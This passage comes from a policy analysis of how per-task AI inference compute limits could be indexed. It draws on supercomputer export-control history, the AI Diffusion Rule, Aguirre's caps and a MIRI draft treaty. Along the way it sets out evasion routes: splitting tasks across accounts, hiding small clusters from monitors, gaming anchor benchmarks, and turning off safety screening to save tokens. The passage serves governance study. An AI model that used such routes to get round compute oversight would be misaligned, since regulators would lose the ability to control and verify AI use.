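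### Doubts about the evidence and the measure

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, repeatedly found that officials had not shown that the machines were widely available. Its September 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, concluded that Tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. In later testimony, GAO said it could not assess the July 1999 increase because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

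The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest supporting evidence. The president's report named ten companies that would supply servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The forecast came from the industry that had asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department had not done its own study of foreign availability. Defense officials told the auditors that the level was based on the market and on what they thought they could control. The other Wassenaar members kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

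Officials also largely skipped the questions about military use. The August 2000 report covered 22 military applications, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), although a government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. The Defense Department later replied that the applications were too numerous and changed too quickly for a complete analysis to be practical.

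However, officials had underestimated the computing power available from clusters. By 1999, people had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, 2.5 times the August 2000 limit. Every machine in such a cluster could be legal to export. The State Department took this as proof that the controls could no longer work, but a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters were not equivalent to a single fast machine. GAO's experts also considered clusters harder to operate than to build.

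A per-task inference limit has the same weakness if a user can split one task into many smaller runs under different accounts. The regulator would have to recognise that the runs are part of one task, much as export officials would have had to know which computers a buyer planned to connect.

MTOPS was also a poor measure of individual machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored memory speed and the connections between processors. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Reviews by GAO, the Defense Science Board, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended abandoning it.

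The new measure of 2006 also loosened the controls. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that 28 of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed for export since 2002, with extensive conditions, would no longer have needed a licence. GAO could not establish why officials had chosen 0.75 weighted teraflops. A regulator that switched an inference limit from tokens to FLOP could similarly loosen the limit without appearing to change it, so it would need to publish how known systems are classified under each unit.

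### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the parameters that training produces, and a closed model is one whose developer keeps them private. Open-weight models needed no licence.

The control began at 10²⁶ training operations and exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. In effect, the limit was:

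limit = the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the level of the most advanced open-weight model

No known open model had reached 10²⁶ operations in January 2025, so the fixed figure applied at first. If a developer then published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and regulators judged models by training compute, closed models trained with less compute than that would no longer need a licence. Officials would not have to forecast the market, because anyone could already download the open model.

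A formula of this kind gives different results depending on whether regulators judge models by training compute or by ability. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights DeepSeek published a week after the rule took effect, matched o1's reported performance with far less than 10²⁶ operations of training. Its release would not have changed a limit based on training compute, but under a limit based on ability it would have exempted closed models weaker than R1, including any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

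The rule's chip limits followed a schedule instead. Approved data-centre companies could install a set amount of computing power in each country outside a group of close US allies. The allowance rose from 633 million units of total processing performance in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 to 320,000 H100 chips. This eightfold rise over two years is a factor of 2.8 a year. The bureau aimed to keep clusters in these countries about 12 months behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. Companies could plan around the schedule, but it depended on the bureau's forecast of how fast training clusters would grow.

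The formula was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Its stated objections were to the burden on companies and the treatment of friendly countries, not to the link to open models.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have limited inference, because it placed no new restrictions on foreign customers who used a model through an app or an API. They could have bought as much inference as the provider would sell.

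### Applying an availability test to a falling limit

Faster hardware and more efficient reasoning make a fixed limit outdated in opposite ways. As ordinary computers became faster, the old export limits covered more of them, so officials raised the limits. An inference limit has to fall instead, because efficiency gains let models reach the ability it was meant to cover without exceeding it. A test of what is widely available can relieve ordinary users whose work exceeds the limit, but it gives no reason to lower the limit.

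The test may even prevent officials from lowering a limit when a system that uses less compute gains the ability they are worried about. If that system is an open-weight model, the ability is already widely available, so under the test, officials should stop controlling it.

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles show how quickly this could happen. GPT-5.2 Pro fell below the hypothetical limit of 10 million tokens in December 2025. Anyone could pay to use it, but only through a provider that could count the tokens. Officials could have lowered the limit then if their test counted an ability as available only once people could use it without a metered provider. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B matched o3-preview's score and ran on a laptop. The test would then have ended the control, about eight months after officials first had reason to tighten it.

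There is a good case for no longer lowering the limit at that point. A lower limit would restrict companies that obey the law, but anyone determined to use the ability could run the open model at home. Further reductions would also soon affect ordinary use. A limit that started at 10¹⁸ FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year would be about 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP after ten years, which a model with ten billion active parameters uses in about 850 tokens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends reviewing controlled technologies periodically, but also recommends excluding small-scale computing from regulation. A limit that keeps falling to cover the same ability will eventually conflict with the second recommendation.

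A test based on benchmark scores could lead officials to lift the control too early. Small open models often match larger ones on mathematics or science questions but do much worse on long tasks with tools, just as a cluster could match a supercomputer's MTOPS rating and still be harder to use. Officials would have to show that the open model actually has the dangerous ability, and that the people they are worried about have the money and skill to use it.

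Companies would also have an interest in the result. The industry supplied the optimistic forecast behind the 190,000-MTOPS limit, and inference providers would have a similar reason to exaggerate what open models can do. Under a formula like the Diffusion Rule's, a developer anywhere could end a control by publishing a sufficiently capable model. That would be reasonable if the ability really had spread, but the limit would no longer protect against it, and officials would need other defences.

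## Proposed international caps: Aguirre's rate limit and the MIRI agreement

Two proposals from 2025 aim to keep dangerous abilities from appearing at all, whereas under an availability test officials give up control once an ability has spread. Both proposals use worldwide compute caps that officials could lower as AI becomes more efficient. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would cap both training compute and the speed of inference, though his inference cap is so high that it would rarely affect a single task. Researchers at MIRI would cap training compute and restrict research that makes AI more efficient. They argue that lowering a cap works only while officials can find the hardware it applies to, so a lasting cap also requires slower research.

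### What Aguirre's caps count

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, because nobody could control it. He would limit compute because the necessary chips are scarce and only a few companies make them. Aguirre's *Appendixes* (2025) define three quantities:

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Training Compute | all computation behind a neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning |
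| Output Compute | all computation behind one output, including the Training Compute of every network involved |
| Inference Compute Rate | the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs |

A computation counts if a different result could have changed the output. The count also includes the computation used to produce any AI-written input, unless a person has significantly changed that input.

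Under these definitions, distillation cannot bring a model below the training cap. A distilled model's Training Compute includes the training of its teacher, so even the smallest student of DeepSeek-R1 would count for more than R1's 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But a model that reached the same ability through better training methods, without a teacher, would have a lower count.

Aguirre would cap the total compute used to produce any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the inference rate at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the rate of 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. Developers would report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In March 2025, the 10²⁷ FLOP cap was higher than the training compute of any existing model.

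In practice, the 10²⁷ FLOP cap would restrict only training. As written, it also limits compute per task, because Output Compute includes inference, but a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could still use 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one answer. That is about 80 million times what o3-preview used per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, assuming o3-preview had 100 billion active parameters. Aguirre's own example of how to introduce the cap applies the figure only to training.

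Aguirre calls both caps "adjustable as appropriate". In his example, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that became safe, for instance because developers could prove their systems safe. He doesn't specify when the agency would review the limit, how it would measure algorithmic progress or how it would calculate the new value.

### A limit on speed

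Like providers' own rate limits, a rate cap slows a task down without limiting its total compute:

compute for one task = FLOP per second × seconds

A rate cap suits Aguirre's aim of preventing AI from operating too quickly, because people cannot supervise a system that works hundreds of times faster than they do. But it is a poor way to block a particular ability. On the same assumption about its size, o3-preview averaged about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s during its 13.8 minutes on each puzzle, which is about 1/7,000 of Aguirre's cap and 1/70 of his reporting level.

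Efficiency gains erode a rate cap gradually. Suppose a large research job takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of three each year. The table compares Aguirre's rate cap with a hypothetical per-task cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Under the per-task cap | Shortest time under the rate cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | forbidden | 7 days |
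| 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | forbidden | 2.3 days |
| 2 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | allowed | 19 hours |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | allowed | 6 hours |

The per-task cap blocks the job for about 20 months and then has no effect on it. The rate cap never blocks the job but is still slowing it after three years. A regulator would have to lower both caps at the same pace to preserve their original effect.

A rate cap is easier to enforce than a per-task cap because nobody has to work out which runs belong to the same task. Aguirre describes chips that need regular permission to continue, or that limit the size of a cluster by connecting only to approved chips. But someone would still have to decide whose work to count together. For a model in steady use, Aguirre approximates the rate by the speed of the whole cluster, which includes the work for every customer. A popular service could therefore exceed the cap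 even if each customer used very little.

Aguirre acknowledges that his caps may not last. He cites a study in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved that fast, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". As hardware gets cheaper, the same rules would also cover smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single chips. He still thinks the caps would provide valuable time to build other forms of control, such as rules based on risk or ability.

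### The thresholds in the MIRI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition. These are its main limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
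| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | banned |

Under the MIRI agreement, inference with existing models would remain legal, with no cap per task. A technical body could limit the FLOP/s of monitored chips, but only to help inspectors tell permitted inference from forbidden work such as secret training. The drafters prefer to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because once such a model exists, governments also have to control inference, which takes more invasive measures.

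MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. MIRI explains on the forum LessWrong that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need either, so it chose low figures. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars and is slightly smaller than the runs used to train some models close to the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

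The reasons for the lower figures are more practical. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those models, but the 10²³ limit would stop people from greatly improving them with further training. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, so hobbyists would not exceed that amount by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless.

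The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP includes a buffer for algorithmic progress. MIRI expected the treaty to take effect one to two years after the proposal, and cited an estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. By then, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025. The buffer relative to DeepSeek-V3 would be gone after one year. The buffer relative to a dangerous model should be larger, but its size is unknown.

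The treaty's procedure for changing a threshold is much faster than the EU's. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it by consensus. Either country could therefore restore a higher limit by refusing to agree. The technical body would test models trained within the limits to judge whether the limits are still appropriate. It would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable.

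### When lowering a cap stops working

A fast procedure doesn't help if the new limit covers hardware that officials cannot find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Governments can lower a training threshold in response, but eventually a small, unmonitored cluster will be enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip became enough.

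The date depends heavily on the rate. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. On the MIRI drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. A home computer with a tenth of an H100's speed can do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in the same time, if it has enough memory.

| Yearly fall in compute | Until 16 H100s can train it in a year | Until one home computer can |
|---|---|---|
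| 3 times | 4.8 years | 9.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |

An inference limit runs into this problem much sooner. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 TB, and 16 H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, so these models already fit on the largest cluster that the MIRI treaty would leave unmonitored. At full speed, that cluster would take about a minute to do the 10¹⁸ FLOP needed for the hypothetical task in the first section. A real run would take longer but would still be unmetered.

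An inference cap could still work for abilities that take far more compute. Barnett suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, running it at that level may require large clusters that governments already monitor. Efficiency gains, about threefold a year based on the MIT price record, would steadily reduce the number of abilities that need this much compute.

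*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that as the threshold falls, inspectors can still supervise chips in monitored facilities, and the few companies that make advanced chips can still track new ones, though both become more expensive. Finding hidden chips becomes intractable first. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI concedes on LessWrong that officials probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

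If the tracking of new chips works, officials have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. This could keep specialised AI chips under control for longer. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and Barnett expects control to fail for those chips.

More hardware can end an agreement even if algorithms do not improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries. As compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so its rival has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and do not forecast how long any real treaty would last.

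Barnett doubts that governments would recognise the point of no return before passing it, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many. He therefore recommends acting early, for example by requiring new chips to report their location and by steering small buyers towards cloud services. Moving buyers to the cloud would also help enforce an inference limit, since cloud providers can measure how much compute each customer uses.

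### Slowing research to preserve a cap

The MIRI agreement would also slow the progress that erodes the cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the size of cluster that governments must monitor shrinks at the same rate. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and about one after two and a half. Its drafters worry more about sudden advances, which would give governments little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) agrees that a ceiling on training compute alone would not pause AI, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve models.

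The treaty would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute needed to develop it. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training across many small sites. Inspectors would let monitored training runs use only methods on an approved list, so a new method would be evidence of illegal research.

These rules fit an inference limit less well. The drafters say in their notes that the research ban must cover algorithms used in inference, but the examples in the treaty text concern training methods and chips. The approved list also applies only to training runs. Someone who wrote a better search program around an old model, as Poetiq did for ARC puzzles, could therefore cut the compute per task without being checked against the list. To protect an inference limit, the treaty text would have to name such programs.

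Slower research could extend the life of a cap considerably. Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that a legal ban would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. If research fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold margin would last about 21 years instead of two, starting from a threefold yearly fall. Starting from a 60-fold yearly fall, it would last between five and six years instead of seven months. Progress might well slow by less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

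Small experiments are the main obstacle to enforcement. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, and he knows of no way to find all clusters that small. But he argues that many ideas work in small tests and fail at scale, so researchers eventually need larger clusters, which are easier to detect. He also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough to make interviews and employment checks feasible.

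Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and AI systems that check developers' code, but says some are not ready for use. Secret state projects would be especially hard to rule out, because governments may refuse to let inspectors into military sites.

AI systems that do research would make the ban much harder to enforce. People can copy such systems easily and may be able to run the smaller ones on consumer hardware. The treaty also permits inference with existing models, and that inference could produce the efficiency gains the treaty forbids people to pursue. In 2025, the drafters judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Scher now expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. He suggests inspecting what models write for signs of forbidden research,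 or restricting chips to approved models. Either measure would mean controlling inference closely, which the drafters hoped to avoid.

### Costs to ordinary users and researchers

The MIRI treaty would allow most current uses of AI but prevent many future ones. Companies could keep offering existing models, and researchers could develop specialised systems for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, sometimes exceeding the training limits. But users would not get more capable general models. MIRI's *Summary* compares the limit of 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some academic groups would have to move their chips into monitored facilities.

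The drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these costs. That argument has little force for readers who consider extinction very unlikely, and it would not justify similar restrictions to protect a limit meant to prevent a lesser danger.

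A commenter on MIRI's LessWrong post objects that the ban starts at a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's, so officials may dismiss it as extreme. MIRI answers that its team focused on safety rather than on what is politically feasible today. Another commenter thinks 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to train a superintelligence. No agreement could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter prefers a plan that does not depend on one. The drafters think that their treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it inadequate.

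Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and concedes that his plan resembles nationalising computation. He replies that the rules would apply directly to only a few large companies, and that regulators could see how much computation the chips perform without seeing users' data or the models. That measurement would be enough to enforce his rate cap, but not a per-task limit.

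## Rules for indexing a per-task limit, compared on one example

Aguirre would let an agency lower his caps but gives no formula for the new value. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU AI Act has no automatic formula either. An indexed limit changes according to a stated rule. A limit of 10 million tokens per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, cut at the average rate of algorithmic progress, would have fallen to 3.3 million after a year, still at least four times what GPT-5.2 Pro then needed. Rules that respond to test results catch up with efficiency gains within weeks or months, but in this example they lower the limit to between 12,000 and 146,000 tokens, where it begins to restrict ordinary work.

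### Five rules after one year

Published work on moving thresholds concerns training compute, so the inference rules below and their settings are hypothetical. L is the limit in tokens per task, and C is the fewest tokens per task that any tested system used to score at least 87.5%. In December 2024, C was 57 million and L was 10 million, or C/5.7. The two rules that depend on test results keep L at C/5.7.

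| Rule | Formula | End of December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | L = 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Scheduled cut | L = 10 million / 3^years | 3.3 million | 1.6 million |
| Anchor benchmark | L = C/5.7, reset every quarter | 10 million | 12,000 to 146,000 |
| Share of current use | L = the level that one task in 200,000 exceeds | 30 million (assumed growth in use) | 62 million (same assumption) |
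| Emergency reset | L = C/5.7, as soon as C falls below L | 12,000 to 146,000 | about 12,000 |
| Tokens needed by the most efficient system | C | 69,000 to 830,000 | about 70,000 |

The figures are ranges because it is uncertain whether GPT-5.2 Pro makes hidden attempts. A regulator who guessed wrong could set the limit twelve times too high or too low.

The rules also differ in who has to do the measuring:

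| Rule | Who measures | Data needed | Delay before the limit catches a more efficient system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | nobody | none | until officials or lawmakers change it |
| Scheduled cut | researchers, once | past rate of progress | years, if progress is faster than the schedule |
| Anchor benchmark | a testing body | scores and full token counts | up to a quarter, plus testing time |
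| Share of current use | providers | tokens for every task | no fixed delay, and possibly never |
| Emergency reset | a testing body, continuously | scores and full token counts | days or weeks after someone tests the system |

### Cutting the limit on a schedule

Once the law sets the rate, a scheduled cut needs no further measurement, so companies can work out the limit years ahead. In the example, the limit is 1.1 million tokens after two years and 370,000 after three.

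The rate is hard to choose. The threefold cut uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. At that rate, the limit would not fall to GPT-5.2 Pro's token use until between early 2027 and mid-2029, depending on how many hidden attempts the model makes. In August 2026, the limit would still be more than 20 times what DeepSeek V4 Flash needs.

Other published rates give very different limits. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the limit would have been 4 million tokens. The price of the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, which would have given a limit of about 320,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro would have exceeded even that limit only if it used several times as many tokens as its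 bill implies.

A schedule can also cut the limit too fast. For the lowest group of GPQA-Diamond scores, the price fell only 1.7-fold a year. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell at that rate, then after three years of threefold annual cuts the requirement would be 31 times the limit, up from 5.7 times. A cap would then stop far more ordinary work than the legislature intended.

### Resetting the limit with an anchor benchmark

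An anchor benchmark is a fixed test set on which a testing body repeatedly measures C. Each quarter, the body would run the most efficient known combinations of model, effort setting and search program to find which reaches the required score with the fewest tokens. The new limit would be a fixed fraction of that token count.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends updating training thresholds regularly, for example quarterly or twice a year. It also recommends that developers count discarded work and justify their estimates in an itemised report that auditors can check. A similar report for inference would have to list hidden attempts, which would show how many tokens GPT-5.2 Pro actually uses.

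The fraction gives the limit a margin against progress between resets. If C falls by a factor of *r* each year, a quarterly reset needs a margin of at least *r*^(1/4), which is 1.3 for a threefold annual fall and 2.4 for a 31-fold one. A margin of 5.7 exceeds both, but it was too small for the last quarter of 2025, when the first released systems matched o3-preview and C fell by a factor of at least 69. The limit would have blocked nothing until the January reset.

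The testing body also has to decide what counts as reaching the score. On 100 puzzles, a system whose true success rate is exactly 87.5% will fall short of that score in roughly half of tests. A strict cut-off would therefore miss some efficient systems, but a looser one would admit weaker systems and push the limit too low. Using 400 puzzles would halve the random error.

An anchor can remain useful after the best models approach the maximum score, because the regulator can still measure how many tokens a score of 87.5% takes when the leaders score 98.5%. Contamination is a more serious problem. If developers have trained on similar puzzles, C falls because models know the format, and the limit falls too, even if a dangerous ability takes as much compute as before. Limits that followed Zhu's two rates, 2.4 times a year with possibly contaminated benchmarks and 1.5 times without them, would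 differ by a factor of four after three years.

A testing body could replace a worn-out anchor by the method statisticians use when they change the basket of goods in a price index. It would run both tests for a quarter, then adjust the limit by the change on the new one:

new limit = old limit × (C on the new test now / C on the new test last quarter)

If the limit is 100,000 tokens and C on the new test falls from 4 million to 3 million, the limit becomes 75,000. The new test can be much harder than the old one, because only the ratio of the two C values affects the limit.

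The closest idea in work on training is effective compute, the compute a model's performance would have required without recent algorithmic improvements. Heim and Koessler suggest that it could one day be measured with a basket of benchmarks, but they advise regulators not to use it yet. Researchers do not agree on which performance measure to use, when to test a model or which prompting methods to allow, and outsiders might need confidential information to check the result. Inference is somewhat easier to check, since anyone can count the tokens an open-weight model generates, but the choice of test and prompting method is just as open to dispute.

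### Fields that improve at different rates

A single anchor cannot track several abilities if efficiency improves faster in some fields than in others. Suppose two dangerous abilities each take 57 million tokens initially. The number of tokens needed then falls 31-fold a year for one and 1.7-fold a year for the other, the fastest and slowest rates in the GPQA-Diamond price record. The table shows what happens to a limit of 10 million tokens if it falls at either rate or at their geometric mean, about 7.3-fold a year.

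| Rate the limit follows | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | How long it covers the faster-improving ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast field | 320,000 | 10,000 | throughout |
| Slow field | 5.9 million | 3.5 million | 7 months |
| Average of the two | 1.4 million | 190,000 | 14 months |

Indexing the limit to the faster-improving field keeps both abilities covered. But after two years the limit is only 10,000 tokens, while the slower-improving ability still takes about 20 million.

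Separate limits for each field would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which field each task belongs to. A user could describe a question about a virus as a programming exercise. The provider would have to read the request to check this, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

### Setting the limit by current use

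Some official thresholds already move with the population they describe. The EU, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, studied a relative threshold for training compute that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. They also expect 103 to 306 models in total to exceed the EU's fixed training compute threshold by the end of 2028.

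The relative count stays steady because compute is concentrated near the frontier. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The count still depends on how many companies can afford the largest runs. If the largest run takes half of all training compute in a year, at most two companies can train at that scale, but if it takes 5%, up to 20 can. This is one reason the forecast ranges so widely, from 6 to 35 models a year.

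A comparable inference rule would set the limit so that one task in 200,000 exceeds it. A provider handling a billion tasks a day would then have about 5,000 above the limit, so the regulator could plan its workload.

However, such a limit tracks heavy use rather than the compute needed for a dangerous ability. Gundlach and colleagues' data show the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rising 3- to 18-fold a year. If the longest tasks grow only threefold a year, the limit rises to 30 million tokens by December 2025, at least 36 times what GPT-5.2 Pro needs. By August 2026 it reaches 62 million, which allows even the original o3-preview run.

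The limit would fall if people did the same tasks with fewer tokens, but a company could cheaply raise it again. In the example, 5,000 additional jobs a day of 20 million tokens each would roughly double the limit and cost about $28,000 a day at V4 Flash's list price for output. Regulators would also depend on providers to report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and Britain have no independent way to verify even the training compute that companies report.

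### Emergency resets

An emergency reset uses the same test as the anchor rule but can happen before the quarter ends. In the example, Gemini 3 Deep Think would probably have triggered one in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro another in December. The limit would then have been between 12,000 and 146,000 tokens by the end of the year, while under the quarterly rule it would still have been 10 million.

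The rules would have differed again the following summer, when V4 Flash reached the score with 71,000 tokens. If the regulator had assumed that GPT-5.2 Pro used 830,000 tokens, the limit at that point would have been 146,000. An emergency reset could have lowered it to about 12,000 in August, while the quarterly rule would not have changed it until October.

This speed makes errors more harmful. A single model that had memorised the test could cut the limit 69-fold overnight. The testing body could reduce this risk by requiring a second result on new, unpublished tasks. The reset could also lapse after 30 days without confirmation, as an emergency change would under MIRI's draft treaty. Neither safeguard helps with systems nobody has tested, such as a search program that its owner keeps private.

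A regulator could combine an emergency reset with a schedule and apply the lower of the two limits. Companies would know the highest the limit could be in any future year, but they could not rule out a sudden cut.

### Planning and incentives

A company that builds a service using 500,000 tokens per job in 2025 could comply with the scheduled limit until late 2027. Under the anchor rule, the service could become illegal in January 2026. A legislature could protect such companies by restricting how far the limit may fall each quarter. If GPT-5.2 Pro uses 830,000 tokens, the effect on the anchor rule is:

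| Largest cut allowed per quarter | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | First limit that catches GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maximum | 146,000 | 146,000 | 146,000 | January |
| Tenfold | 1 million | 146,000 | 146,000 | April |
| Threefold | 3.3 million | 1.1 million | 370,000 | July |

Each gain in predictability therefore leaves the ability uncovered for longer. Sudden changes are easier to accept for a trigger than for a cap.

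An index also gives companies a reason to influence the measurements. Some would hide efficient methods to keep the limit high, but their competitors may want it lower. A company whose products use few tokens could pay for a specialised puzzle solver and publish it to bring down the limit for rivals whose agents run for hours, even if the solver did nothing useful outside the anchor benchmark.

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that a developer cannot escape regulation by lowering only one of them. This would protect against creative accounting, but real efficiency gains could still bring a model under both thresholds. A cost limit set at the same fraction of o3-preview's $4,560 per puzzle would have been $800, and GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.64.

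They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society. An inference limit needs a similar exemption for models that screen answers for dangerous content. Without it, a company close to the limit could save tokens by turning off the screening.

### When the limit reaches ordinary tasks

Even if the index is measured perfectly, the limit falls as a dangerous ability needs less compute, until it reaches the amount people use for ordinary tasks. So many harmless tasks then exceed the limit that exceeding it is almost no evidence of danger.

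A hypothetical provider handles a billion ordinary tasks and 1,000 dangerous ones. The ordinary tasks use a median of 3,000 tokens, and about two-thirds of them use between 500 and 19,000. The dangerous tasks initially use a median of 57 million tokens, and about two-thirds of them are within a factor of four of that. Both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 orders of magnitude, respectively. A limit of 10 million tokens catches about 900 of the dangerous tasks.

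The table shows what happens if dangerous tasks need fewer tokens, ordinary use stays the same, and the regulator lowers the limit to keep catching those 900.

| Fall in tokens for dangerous tasks | Limit | Ordinary tasks above the limit | Dangerous share of tasks above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 5,300 | 1 in 7 |
| 10-fold | 1 million | 810,000 | 1 in 900 |
| 100-fold | 100,000 | 28 million | 1 in 32,000 |
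| 1,000-fold | 10,000 | 257 million | 1 in 290,000 |

In the last row, the limit covers a quarter of all ordinary tasks. The ARC-AGI-1 example came close to that row in 20 months. The tokens needed fell about 800-fold, so the anchor rule would put the limit near 12,000 tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-R1 generated for one competition mathematics question.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should receive more scrutiny and what officials can measure. In this example, token counts are still easy to measure but no longer distinguish the tasks that deserve scrutiny.

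An index can still work if ordinary tasks become more efficient at the same pace as dangerous ones. If both medians fall tenfold, a limit of 1 million again catches only 5,300 ordinary tasks. But if people use the savings to take on longer jobs instead of keeping to the same tasks, the two distributions move closer together.

It can also work for a limited time if the regulator can handle many false alarms. The number of false alarms the regulator can handle determines the lowest useful limit, and the index works until the limit falls to that level. If officials can examine 10,000 of every billion ordinary tasks, the lowest useful limit in the example is about 7.7 million tokens. A limit that falls threefold a year reaches that level in less than three months. If an automated check can handle a million per billion, the limit can fall to about 890,000 tokens, which takes a little over two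 years.

The outlook is better for abilities that initially need far more compute than ordinary use, such as week-long research projects that take billions of tokens. Even for these, an availability test would end the control once people can run the ability on their own computers.

### Using the limit to prompt a test

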